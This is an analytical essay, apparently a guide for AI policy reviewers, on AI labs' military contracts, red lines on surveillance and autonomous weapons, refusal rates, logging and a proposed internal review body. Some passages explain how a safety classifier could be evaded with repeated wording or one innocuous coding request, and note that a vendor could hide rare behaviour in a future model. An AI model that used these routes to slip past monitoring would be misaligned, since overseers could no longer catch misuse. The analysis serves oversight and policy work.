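On weapons, Amodei argued that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. This is mainly a claim about whether a product is fit for a purpose, which a manufacturer is usually well placed to judge. But his public statement gave no error rates, so readers had to take his word for it. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability,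 but according to Amodei the Pentagon did not accept.

Shoker and Khlaaf object to leaving these questions to either side. Shoker thinks a democracy is in trouble if it has to rely on the good intentions of wealthy chief executives. She points out that AI models, defence agencies and war zones are all opaque, and that the public doesn't have to accept ethical limits set by private companies. Khlaaf also thinks it is undemocratic for AI labs to settle such questions.

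Their objection applies to both answers, because voters can't see what a secret contract says, whether it permits all lawful uses or contains red lines. The right remedy seems to be for Congress to write the limits and for the contracts to be public where possible, but that doesn't help a reviewer whose company has to answer by Friday. She can favour terms that leave room for lawmakers to act later. She could also ask the company to publish the limit and its reasons, and oppose any clause that the company can never withdraw from. According to Allison-Hope and Levine, draft rules for civilian AI contracts from the General Services Administration would require such a clause, an "irrevocable" licence for "any lawful Government purpose".

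### When officials decide what is lawful

A contract that permits all lawful uses is only as strict as the customer's interpretation of the law, and outsiders often can't see that interpretation. Shoker gives two examples. Lawyers in the George W. Bush administration wrote memoranda approving interrogation methods that independent observers considered torture. The Obama administration systematically left certain civilians out of its counts of people killed by drone strikes. A supplier bound to permit all lawful uses would have had little basis to object to either, because officials had already decided their actions were lawful.

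Allison-Hope and Levine make three criticisms of the "all lawful uses" standard. First, American law has gaps, including the lack of a federal privacy law. Second, a government can signal that it does not intend to follow its own laws, and they cite statements by Trump and Hegseth and the dismantling of a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians. Third, a company that accepts the standard for the US government will find it harder to resist the same demand from other governments. The third criticism may be the hardest for companies to answer. They could offer the standard only to governments they trust, but then they would be judging governments, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

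But someone has to interpret a company's limits too, for example to decide whether "mass" surveillance includes tracking a thousand people at a protest. Since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, the Pentagon's lawyers would usually have answered such questions. A written limit may still help, because an officer or government lawyer who objects to a programme can cite it, and the company has grounds to end the contract if a breach becomes public. These options are weaker than prevention, but neither would exist under an all-lawful-uses contract.

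Allison-Hope and Levine would use international human rights law as the standard. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business, companies are already expected to honour that law as far as they can when national law conflicts with it. Human rights law has more settled definitions than a company's own "values", and it applies in every country. The company would still have to decide whether a particular surveillance programme respected human rights law, and the Pentagon would probably reject this standard for the same reason it rejected Anthropic's terms.

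### Whether a limit based on unreliability expires

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected to them because today's models are not capable enough. As models improve, Anthropic's stated reason for the limit will weaken, and the company could then drop the limit without changing its principles.

Shoker finds this troubling. She thinks Anthropic is open to weapons that current American policy would not allow, and that its commitments could change according to criteria outsiders don't know. She is right about the criteria but may overstate how strict American policy is, because Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve them. Anthropic's present limit is therefore stricter than the directive. If Anthropic dropped that limit but still insisted on "proper oversight", its position might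 be close to the Pentagon's.

Suppose tests show that a model mistakes civilian lorries for military ones once in 200 times, while trained crews do so once in 100. If the company objected only because the model was unreliable, its objection is now much weaker. If people at the company also believe that a machine should never decide whom to kill, the lower error rate doesn't address that objection. They should write that objection down from the start, because it will look like an excuse if they first mention it after the model passes the test.

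The same average error rate can also be more dangerous when errors happen together. Imagine a hundred drones that each make one targeting decision a day. If crews operate them and each crew errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, there will be about one error a day. If every drone runs the same model, one unfamiliar camouflage pattern could cause all of them to err at once. There might be no errors for 99 days and a hundred on the next. The average is the same, but a hundred errors at once could destroy a whole convoy of refugees.

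A reviewer can deal with expiry by writing into the limit the condition that ends it. For instance, the ban could stay in force until the model makes fewer errors than trained crews in tests that both sides designed, including tests with decoys and jammed signals. Showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake, by the rule of thumb from the intercepted-messages case. The clause should also specify what happens if nobody runs the tests, because a ban that lapses on a fixed date will lapse whether or not the model has improved.

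Amodei's main reason for the surveillance limit, by contrast, becomes stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can combine more records about more people. He also made a reliability argument to the Pentagon, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. That argument could stop applying as models become more reliable, so a reviewer should keep it separate from the main reason.

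### One refusal among eight suppliers

The Pentagon now has eight AI suppliers, so a job is blocked only if all eight refuse it. Even if each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, that would happen about once in 256 cases. Hegseth made a version of this argument in February when he told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

A refusal can still cause delay or leave the customer with a worse product. Claude was in enough military systems that the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove it. Michael kept negotiating after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was offering for cyber defence. The government evidently still wanted something from Anthropic that its other suppliers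 could not fully provide.

Having several suppliers also weakens the Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic as a danger. If the others are good enough, one company's refusal can't obstruct the military for long. The best reply is that replacing a model takes time, and that contractors may have built Claude into systems where a failure would be hard to notice. That justifies an orderly transition, which Amodei had offered, but it seems a weaker reason for telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic altogether.

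Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures that followed its refusal could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. These are Anthropic's own figures, submitted in a lawsuit, though Lin noted that the government had not rebutted the revenue estimate.

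Anthropic's refusal may make other suppliers less likely to refuse, at least until the appeals are over. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Trade groups told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. If Anthropic wins the appeals, its refusal could have the opposite effect.

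A refusal can also matter by making a disagreement public. Shoker's one consolation about the dispute is that people could see an argument that would normally have happened in private. Some employees will also think that their company shouldn't take part in mass surveillance even if a competitor is certain to do it instead, and estimating what the other seven suppliers will do doesn't address that objection.

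### What a safety researcher can establish

A safety researcher has authority on some of these questions but only a personal opinion on others. The two kinds of question are easy to confuse because a single sentence often involves both. For example, the claim "Claude is not safe enough for autonomous weapons" combines a measurement of how often Claude fails with a judgment about how much failure is tolerable.

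| Subject | What a researcher can test | What remains a political or moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | How often the model misidentifies targets, and whether copies of it fail together | How many wrongful deaths are tolerable, and whether a machine should ever choose a human target |
| Domestic surveillance | How many people's records the model can combine, and how often it links them to the wrong person | Whether the government should do this to people it doesn't suspect |
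| The vendor's control | Whether the company can change a deployed model, and whether a new version refuses more tasks | Who ought to have that power |
| Other suppliers | How their models perform on the same tests | Whether to refuse something that others will supply |

Better measurements don't always bring agreement, as surveillance shows. Suppose a model links purchased location records to named people with 97% accuracy. Across ten million people, it would link 300,000 to somebody else's movements, and a researcher should report that. If engineers raise the accuracy to 99.9%, the model misidentifies only 10,000 people, but everyone else is under more accurate surveillance, which critics of the programme may consider worse.

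Better technical evidence might have narrowed the dispute over the vendor's control. Anthropic showed that a deployed Claude model is static, that the company can't access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin pointed out that the government's record did not explain why testing would miss it.

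A researcher could have helped both sides by explaining that testing will probably catch a new version that refuses many ordinary military tasks, but is much less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in one rare situation. No developer can promise that its models are free of such behaviour, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

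A researcher could also test the D.C. Circuit majority's fear of overly constrained models. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before a customer signs a contract, the researcher can run several hundred of the customer's real tasks and count the refusals. The customer needs that count even if the company has accepted all lawful uses, because the model might still refuse one task in twenty.

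When a researcher writes up her results, she should keep the finding and the recommendation in separate sentences. An invented example might read, "The model labelled 31 of 1,000 civilian lorries as military, trained crews labelled 12 of them as military, and nobody has tested the model with decoys. I recommend that we do not sell it for this use." An executive, a general or a member of Congress can then reject the recommendation without disputing the numbers.

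## Putting limits into contracts and checking use

A company that decides to keep a red line, such as "no mass domestic surveillance", still has to get its customer to observe it. To do that, the contract has to settle what counts as surveillance, where the model may run, who controls its refusals, who can read the logs, and what the company may do after a breach. The best public example is the agreement that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026, for the Pentagon's classified networks, because OpenAI published some of the clauses and amended them within days. It has not published the rest, which could contain a definition or exception that changes what the published clauses mean.

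### The prohibition

OpenAI's three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published on February 28 is weaker. It starts by allowing "all lawful purposes", and most of the restrictions that follow refer to existing law or Pentagon policy.

The weapons clause, for example, bans the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line has no such condition. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets, so there may be weapons for which no rule requires human control. The clause would not stop the model from independently directing those weapons.

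A reviewer can find such gaps by picking a use the company wants to refuse, assuming that government lawyers have approved it, and checking whether the clause still forbids it. If it doesn't, the clause only restates the law. That has some value, because an illegal use would also breach the contract, but the company hasn't obtained the limit it announced.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI tied similar limits to rules that the Pentagon interprets, and during an operation often only the government interprets them. Tillipman thinks this difference helps explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms after rejecting Anthropic's.

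The Pentagon can also rewrite some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published text, only Directive 3000.09 has a date, and that reference is in a sentence about testing. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, OpenAI's national security lead said the company intended the phrase to mean the law at the time of signing. One party's intention is weaker than a written date, and the White House has since ordered a rewrite of the directive. A drafter could settle this by specifying "the law and policy in force on February 27, 2026, or as later amended, whichever is stricter."

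### The March amendment on surveillance

The February clauses required the Pentagon to follow several surveillance laws when handling "private information" and banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. EFF, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide.

Purchased data was a bigger gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance without breaking the law. Amodei had made a similar argument. Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that a clause naming only "private information" left purchased location, browsing and financial records available for analysis.

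After criticism from the public and staff, Sam Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. OpenAI announced the new language on March 2.

| Subject | Published February 28 | Added March 2 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | "Private information" | Personal or identifiable information that the Pentagon buys | Whether location records without names are "identifiable" |
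| Acts | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Whether this includes searching records the Pentagon already holds |
| Intent | Not mentioned | The ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance | Americans' data that turns up in a search for foreigners |
| Agencies | Not mentioned | Defence intelligence agencies need a new agreement | Other units that run searches for them |

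Under the amendment, an officer who buys Americans' location records to track them would now breach the contract, even if the purchase was legal. Harder cases depend on words that OpenAI has not publicly defined.

"Surveillance" may be the most important of them. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, explains that the government has long used the word to mean collecting data, not searching data it already has. The amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data, but only as a form of tracking, surveillance or monitoring. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, similarly doubts that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral observer, since he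 co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Laperruque reaches the same conclusion from the government's past arguments in surveillance cases.

The limit covers only intentional surveillance, so it could also leave a great deal of surveillance unrestricted. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. A former Pentagon AI official, speaking anonymously to The Intercept, called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card".

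Removing names from the records may not help much. An OpenAI researcher, giving personal opinions in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can de-anonymise people at scale from unstructured text. If "identifiable" means that the file contains a person's name, the clause does not cover these cases.

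Most of these gaps could be closed by a definition such as "Surveillance includes searching, combining or summarising records about people in the United States that the Department holds or has bought." Checking this draft against test cases shows that it would also forbid a payroll clerk from looking up a sergeant's address, so it would need an exception for personnel records. "People in the United States" is deliberately wider than the contract's "U.S. persons", which in surveillance law generally means citizens and permanent residents, but not a student on a visa.

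OpenAI's account of the law shows why a company should want such a definition. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, told a member of the public that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data on a large scale. In response, The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the practice, and to the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location data, which the agency's lawyers had approved. A company that believes the law already forbids a practice may not bargain for a clause forbidding it.

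It is also unclear how firmly the March terms bind the Pentagon. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the services, while Mulligan told Fortune that the agreement itself would bar those agencies from using them. Carson doubted that the contract contained this exclusion, because the exclusion would keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract. The contract document that has been released can't settle the question because it dates from February 27, before the amendment.

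### Where the model runs

OpenAI can be more confident about its weapons red line because the agreement covers only the cloud, where the model runs on servers in a data centre. OpenAI does not supply models for "edge" devices such as drones, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. The researcher writing in Windows on Theory adds that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, which requires a model on board.

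This is a good example of a limit that doesn't depend on how anyone reads a clause. But it is narrower than OpenAI's statement that autonomous weapons use "cannot happen". A drone with a working radio link could take instructions from a model in a data centre, which might be enough against an enemy with no jamming equipment. An analyst who wants forty buildings ranked for an airstrike needs only a chat window, so a ban on edge devices doesn't affect that use. The same researcher expects that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets, and wants very extensive testing first.

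A reviewer also can't tell from the word "cloud" what the company can see. An ordinary cloud service is connected to the internet, so the developer can update the model and check the traffic. A classified cloud may be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet, so somebody has to carry updates in and get permission to take any findings out. OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, including by running and updating classifiers. It has not explained how the results would get from a classified network to the people who decide whether to act on them.

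### Who controls the refusals

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply models with the guardrails off. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because software can stop a forbidden request before any harm occurs. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and she asks which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. OpenAI has not published a clause that resolves this.

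The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum requires "any lawful use" terms and directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told employees he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He seems to be describing safeguards that the government tolerates more than a right that OpenAI can enforce.

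A contract document released to The Intercept, labelled P00003, required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It did not list the requests that the models should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably meant few or no safeguards.

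OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase. But another released document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. There may have been two versions with the same number. The February 27 contract has the same heading about refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it. On this evidence, the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed. Outsiders can't tell whether the final contract includes a similar request in different words.

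A request like this belongs in a policy review even if engineers regard it as a product specification. When a lab can't monitor a customer, the model's refusals may be the only limit still working, and engineers can weaken them without changing the usage policy.

Reviewers should not oppose every reduction in refusals, because some are harmless. An army doctor who asks about nerve agent antidotes, for example, needs an answer. But a single refusal rate counts needless and necessary refusals together. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 requests, and the model refuses the 20 that cross a red line along with 40 harmless ones, for a refusal rate of 6%. If the contract caps the rate at 1%, the model may refuse only ten requests, so it has to comply with at least ten of the forbidden ones. A safer contract would set a low target refusal rate for an agreed list of ordinary military tasks and a high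 one for an agreed list of forbidden tasks. The reviewer should see both lists and the results for each new version of the model.

### Google's agreement

Google signed its own classified agreement on April 27, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google has not published the terms. The reported wording comes from a news story that Reuters could not verify, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post.

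In that wording, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web describes this as advisory, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that critics consider the contract language behind both Google's and OpenAI's commitments not legally binding. For Google, the criticism seems right, because contract drafters normally write "shall not" to impose a duty, while "is not intended for" records an expectation. A court might still give the sentence some weight, but the agreement reportedly also denies Google "any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

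OpenAI's amendment is firmer on this point because it uses "shall not". Google's text is broader in one respect, because it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not. It is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight comes at the end of the sentence and could apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it applies to both, Google has accepted mass surveillance of Americans, provided there is appropriate human oversight. Google's spokesperson used the same word order in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Splitting Google's sentence in two would remove the ambiguity.

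The bigger difference is who controls the safety stack. OpenAI says it controls its own, whereas Google's contract reportedly requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If that is accurate, Google's researchers could train a model to refuse to pick targets, and the government could then ask Google to remove the refusal. A reviewer who can't get such a clause deleted could ask for a list of settings that nobody may change and a written record of every change to the others.

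### Logs and cleared staff

Someone has to read the logs to learn whether a customer is keeping to a limit. A contract should specify what the system records, how long the records are kept, who may read them, and what those readers may tell the company. OpenAI has published none of these terms for its classified agreement. The February 27 document has a section called "System Oversight" that might cover them, but the government redacted the whole section, according to The Intercept.

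The released papers on Google and xAI contain no oversight section. The companies' classified deals may include oversight terms, but The Intercept was still waiting for the government to hand over those documents when it published.

Privacy terms can make monitoring harder. ChatGPT Mil, the version for the Pentagon's unclassified portal, keeps data inside the military's environment and out of training, according to Fortune (2026). Most customers would want that, but if the data never leaves, OpenAI can check for misuse only with software or staff inside the environment. A reviewer should ask whether it has either.

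Windows on Theory argues that a safety stack doesn't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, precisely because the surveillance is "mass". The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If a classifier caught only 1% of improper requests, each independently of the others, a programme that made 1,000 such requests would almost certainly set off at least one alarm.

The argument fails when the requests resemble each other, because wording that gets past the classifier once may get past it every time. It also fails if the customer needs only one request. An analyst could ask the model to write a program that matches location records to names, and then run the program on ten million people without using the model again. The monitoring software would have only that one request to check, and the request would look like an ordinary coding task.

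Even a complete log can leave out the reason for an order. The same researcher imagines a tax agency that replaces its staff with AI models. A model ordered to audit someone can't tell whether the agency's leaders chose that person for political reasons. Someone reviewing the logs might notice if most of the people chosen for audits belonged to one party, but only by comparing thousands of cases with information from outside the system.

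OpenAI's answer to much of this is its promise to keep security-cleared engineers and researchers "in the loop". The contract document says the engineers may also go to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" to help people there set up and use the system. OpenAI wrote in its May letter to Amnesty International that embedded staff would also provide oversight.

Helping a customer conflicts with checking that customer for misuse. An engineer who has spent six months helping a command get its work done will find it awkward to report that command. There may also be far too few engineers to watch the users. The Pentagon employs about 2.8 million people, though only some of them will use the classified system. It would be better to have a researcher with a security clearance do the checking, provided the researcher doesn't serve the customer and reports to someone outside the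 public sector team.

Finding that researcher may be difficult. According to ClearanceJobs, Mulligan told a conference that roughly half of OpenAI's research team "aren't U.S. persons". American security clearances normally require citizenship, so at least half the team probably couldn't get one, and many of the others won't have applied. The person who knows most about a particular model failure may therefore lack the clearance needed to observe it.

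The May letter also used the future tense for some of the controls, more than ten weeks after signing: OpenAI "will incorporate technical guardrails". This may mean only that the company was deploying gradually, as Altman had promised. A reviewer should still ask which controls are running today and treat the others as plans.

### Suspending a customer

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. Tillipman doubts this would help much. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later, which may take months or years.

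OpenAI's deal may not be an ordinary contract. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a prototype "other transaction agreement", according to DefenseScoop. Documents obtained by The Intercept describe the classified deal as an extension of that award. Other transaction agreements fall outside the law that normally governs contract disputes, so the parties have only the remedies they wrote into the agreement. OpenAI might therefore have better or worse termination rights than most contractors, and nothing it has published shows which.

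Termination is also a poor remedy for most breaches. A company won't withdraw its model from the whole military because one analyst searched for a former spouse. If a general misuses the model during a war, the government may not let the company leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until they had a replacement. In its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI took a milder position than in its February announcement, promising to "work with the Department to remediate" any violations it found.

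A reviewer could propose a step between talking to the customer and withdrawing the service: "If the company has good evidence that a user has crossed a red line, it may suspend that user's account within 24 hours, and will keep all other accounts running." The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes this harder, because it requires the government's knowledge and approval before a vendor disables a system the military depends on. The government might use the contract to approve suspensions of single accounts in advance, but it is much less likely to do so for a whole command.

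Clear definitions matter in contracts too. A company that suspends a customer and then loses in court may owe damages, so its executives will hesitate to act on a clause that a judge could read either way.

### Other agencies and resellers

A limit in one contract doesn't apply to other customers. OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies could still allow an officer elsewhere in the Pentagon to run a search on their behalf, and Laperruque asks how the exclusion would work in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff. The exclusion's scope also depends on what counts as an intelligence agency. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app data, is a combatant command, so the exclusion as OpenAI describes it would not have stopped that purchase.

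OpenAI could also lift the exclusion later. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place. According to the Windows on Theory post, OpenAI's leaders have promised to announce any such change publicly.

The Pentagon contract does not cover civilian agencies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced a separate agreement that offers its models to federal, state, local and tribal governments with no licence fee. A police department that joins has not agreed to the surveillance clause in the Pentagon contract. A company that wants the same limit to apply everywhere has to put it in every agreement, or in the usage policy with no exceptions. It should also forbid customers from running tasks for an agency that the agency is not allowed to run itself.

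Resellers create a similar gap. The Intercept (2024) reported that Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, about seven months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. The Pentagon experiments that Wired's unnamed sources described reportedly ran that year on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's own terms.

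If so, the Pentagon may not have broken any rule that applied to it. OpenAI had banned military use, but the Pentagon had agreed to Microsoft's terms. An OpenAI employee who read only the published policy would have believed that the military could not use the company's models.

Anthropic's current usage policy tries to prevent this by binding people who use its models through a cloud provider. The supply contract should also require the reseller to include the limits in its own contracts, name its government customers and suspend those that break the rules. Even then, the developer depends on the reseller to check for violations. Some military users access Claude through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. Tillipman notes that the terms for such a product may be in a private agreement between the two companies, which the developer's direct contract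 with the government doesn't control.

### Classified use and the strike on Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that it was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). By June, the Pentagon was investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility. US Central Command was using Maven, which relies on Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and help match weapons to them.

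When Bloomberg asked about Claude's part in the strike, Amodei replied, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, a principle he thought "was obeyed here".

The Next Web rightly points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei could know that Maven's design requires a person to approve each strike, but he could not tell from the design whether anyone examined this one properly. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers presumably worked at once, so each may have had much longer per target, but only the records would show whether they did. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked at a workshop in June, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

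According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued in court that it lacked the access to sabotage a military operation. But a company that can't see or stop what its model is doing also can't enforce a red line. Giving it more access would make the limits easier to enforce but would also revive the Pentagon's fear of interference.

Read-only access for a few cleared people would avoid most of that problem, since they could inspect the logs but not change the model. Their uncleared colleagues would still need some information, so the contract could require the Pentagon to answer a fixed set of unclassified questions within 30 days of a serious incident, such as whether the model proposed or ranked the target, whether a person checked the underlying evidence, and whether the model's output contained an error. Researchers could then try to reproduce any error on invented data.

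The Pentagon may refuse even that, and the company then has to decide whether to sell anyway. If it does sell, it should describe the limit as a promise the customer has made and the company cannot check.

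## Designing a standing review body

The checks described so far happen only if someone asks for them. A permanent body could apply the same rules to every government contract and record the results. The most detailed public design is by Alex Turner, who wrote it in early 2026 while he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He hoped Google would use the 25-page design as a counteroffer to the Pentagon, but Google signed its classified deal without adopting it. Turner (2026) later published a version for any AI company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. He used a language model to help with the legal wording, and experts suggested improvements to earlier drafts.

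### The two standards

Turner's first standard forbids using the company's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets, unless a person has appropriate control over each attack. An identifiable, accountable person must form an independent judgment about the target, the risk to civilians and the law. A system fails this standard if it produces recommendations too quickly, or too many of them, for anyone to evaluate properly, even if an officer approves every one. Turner sets no minimum time per decision, so the review body would weigh the number of recommendations per officer, the time available, the quality of the information and the design of the interface.

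The standard also covers a model that is only one component of a targeting system. To defend its part in the drone-swarm trial, a company in OpenAI's position would have to show that a commander controlled each attack. It could not easily defend itself by saying that its model only translated orders.

The standard still permits automatic defences against missiles, shells and drones already in flight, but not strikes on the site that launched them. It also permits logistics, communications, research that involves no live use against real targets, and intelligence analysis that supports human targeting decisions without replacing them.

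The second standard forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles, risk scores or threat assessments of people who haven't been individually identified as subjects of investigation. This includes purchased data, whether or not the agency calls buying it "collection". This would close most of the gaps critics found in OpenAI's March amendment. The agency would need a judge's approval for each person who is American, wherever they are, or who is on American soil.

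An agency could analyse specific people abroad if they are subjects of lawful operations. In a war zone, it could also use AI to distinguish fighters from civilians or to identify unknown people, but the first standard would govern any attack that followed. Statistical research is allowed everywhere if it doesn't single anyone out. The hypothetical agency's request that Claude flag intercepted messages would be a hard case, because flagging a message comes close to assessing its sender as a threat.

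Turner would allow work that falls under either standard only where the company can monitor the model and suspend a user within 72 hours. Customers on a network with no outside connection would get narrow models for jobs such as translation. Researchers would first remove the models' other abilities until restoring them was no longer worthwhile, and the licence would expire after a year.

### Seven members and two kinds of review

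The company's Chief Scientist appoints the seven members, who normally serve two years. At least four come from AI research and two from the public sector team. The seventh comes from outside AI research and engineering, and might be a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. Turner calls this "independent expertise", but the person could still be an employee. A company lawyer attends without a vote. Two or three members hold top-secret clearances and give the others unclassified summaries of what they see. Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews and have at least four full-time staff.

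A public sector member must withdraw from reviewing any contract that her own team or management chain originated, negotiated or mainly manages, but she can vote on her colleagues' other contracts.

If one of the research members judges that a contract could plausibly involve either standard, the body reviews it before anyone signs. The body has ten business days after confirming that the documents are complete, and can add up to ten more by issuing a written hold. If it misses the deadline, the contract may go ahead. All other contracts proceed at once. The body can review them within 15 business days and audits a sample every year.

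Each review ends in a written finding that the contract is compliant, needs modification or is non-compliant. Only the Chief Scientist or the chief executive can override a finding of non-compliance, and they must explain why in writing. Once a year the body reports to all staff who work on the AI systems concerned. It tells them how many contracts it reviewed, what it found, how often leaders overrode it, and whether it still disagreed after reading their explanations.

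### An invented targeting contract

Suppose a military command wants a model to read surveillance reports and propose buildings for airstrikes. The command expects 600 proposals a day. Four officers working ten-hour shifts would approve or reject them, so each officer would review 150 proposals, with four minutes for each. The command agrees to let the company monitor the model because Turner's rules would otherwise exclude the contract.

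| Business day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The body confirms that it has the draft contract, the technical plans and the command's legal analysis. A research member judges that the first standard may apply. One public sector member withdraws because her team negotiated the deal. |
| 8 | The body issues a written hold, moving its deadline from day 10 to day 20, and asks for a trial with real officers. |
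| 17 | In the trial, officers needed 15 minutes to check a proposal. The body votes 5–1 that the contract is non-compliant. The dissenter, from the public sector team, considers the proposals to be permitted intelligence analysis. |
| 19 | The Chief Scientist receives the finding. |
| 21 | The Chief Scientist refers it to the chief executive. |
| 26 | The chief executive decides to proceed, explaining in writing that the command has promised more officers within six months. The company signs. |
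| 33 | The body considers the explanation and maintains its finding, again by 5–1. |
| 43 | The body sends the finding, the explanation and its reply to a committee of the company's board, which need not act. |
| 60 | An engineer on the project asks whether it complies. Within ten business days, she learns that the chief executive overrode a finding under the first standard. |
| Year's end | The report to AI staff counts one override by the chief executive, with the body still in disagreement. |

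Turner limits how long a finding can take to reach the chief executive, but sets no deadline for the chief executive. Leaders generally have 30 days to explain an override, but if the contract hasn't been signed yet, they must explain the override before anyone signs it.

The engineer's question could matter more than the yearly report. After an answer like that, the company may not require her to keep working on the project. Her colleagues elsewhere would see only the count, not the contract's name, the four minutes per target or the chief executive's reason.

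The trial also shows how to fix the contract. If each proposal takes 15 minutes to check, four officers can check 160 a day, so the command could either cap the model's output at 160 a day or assign 15 officers. Finding that the contract "needs modification" on those terms might have achieved more than finding it non-compliant.

### Concessions to the business side

Turner expected Google's cloud division to push deals through any loophole and the Pentagon to not want any terms, and he thought the company's lawyers were unlikely to tighten his drafting. He therefore tried to make the body as painless as he could for its opponents. Two seats give the sales side a hearing and bring in knowledge of military contracting, while the other five members have no career stake in defence revenue.

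The short deadlines respond to the sales team's most predictable complaint, that a review will lose the customer. Turner describes delays as capped at ten days, but a review with a hold can take twenty, plus four for the finding to reach the chief executive. The total is nearly five weeks, counted only from when the body accepts that the documents are complete.

He also assumed that the other side would object to something, so he included inessential terms that he could give up, such as the power to send a disputed finding to the board of directors. This is sensible bargaining, but he has now published which term is expendable, so a company that borrows the text will need a different one to trade away.

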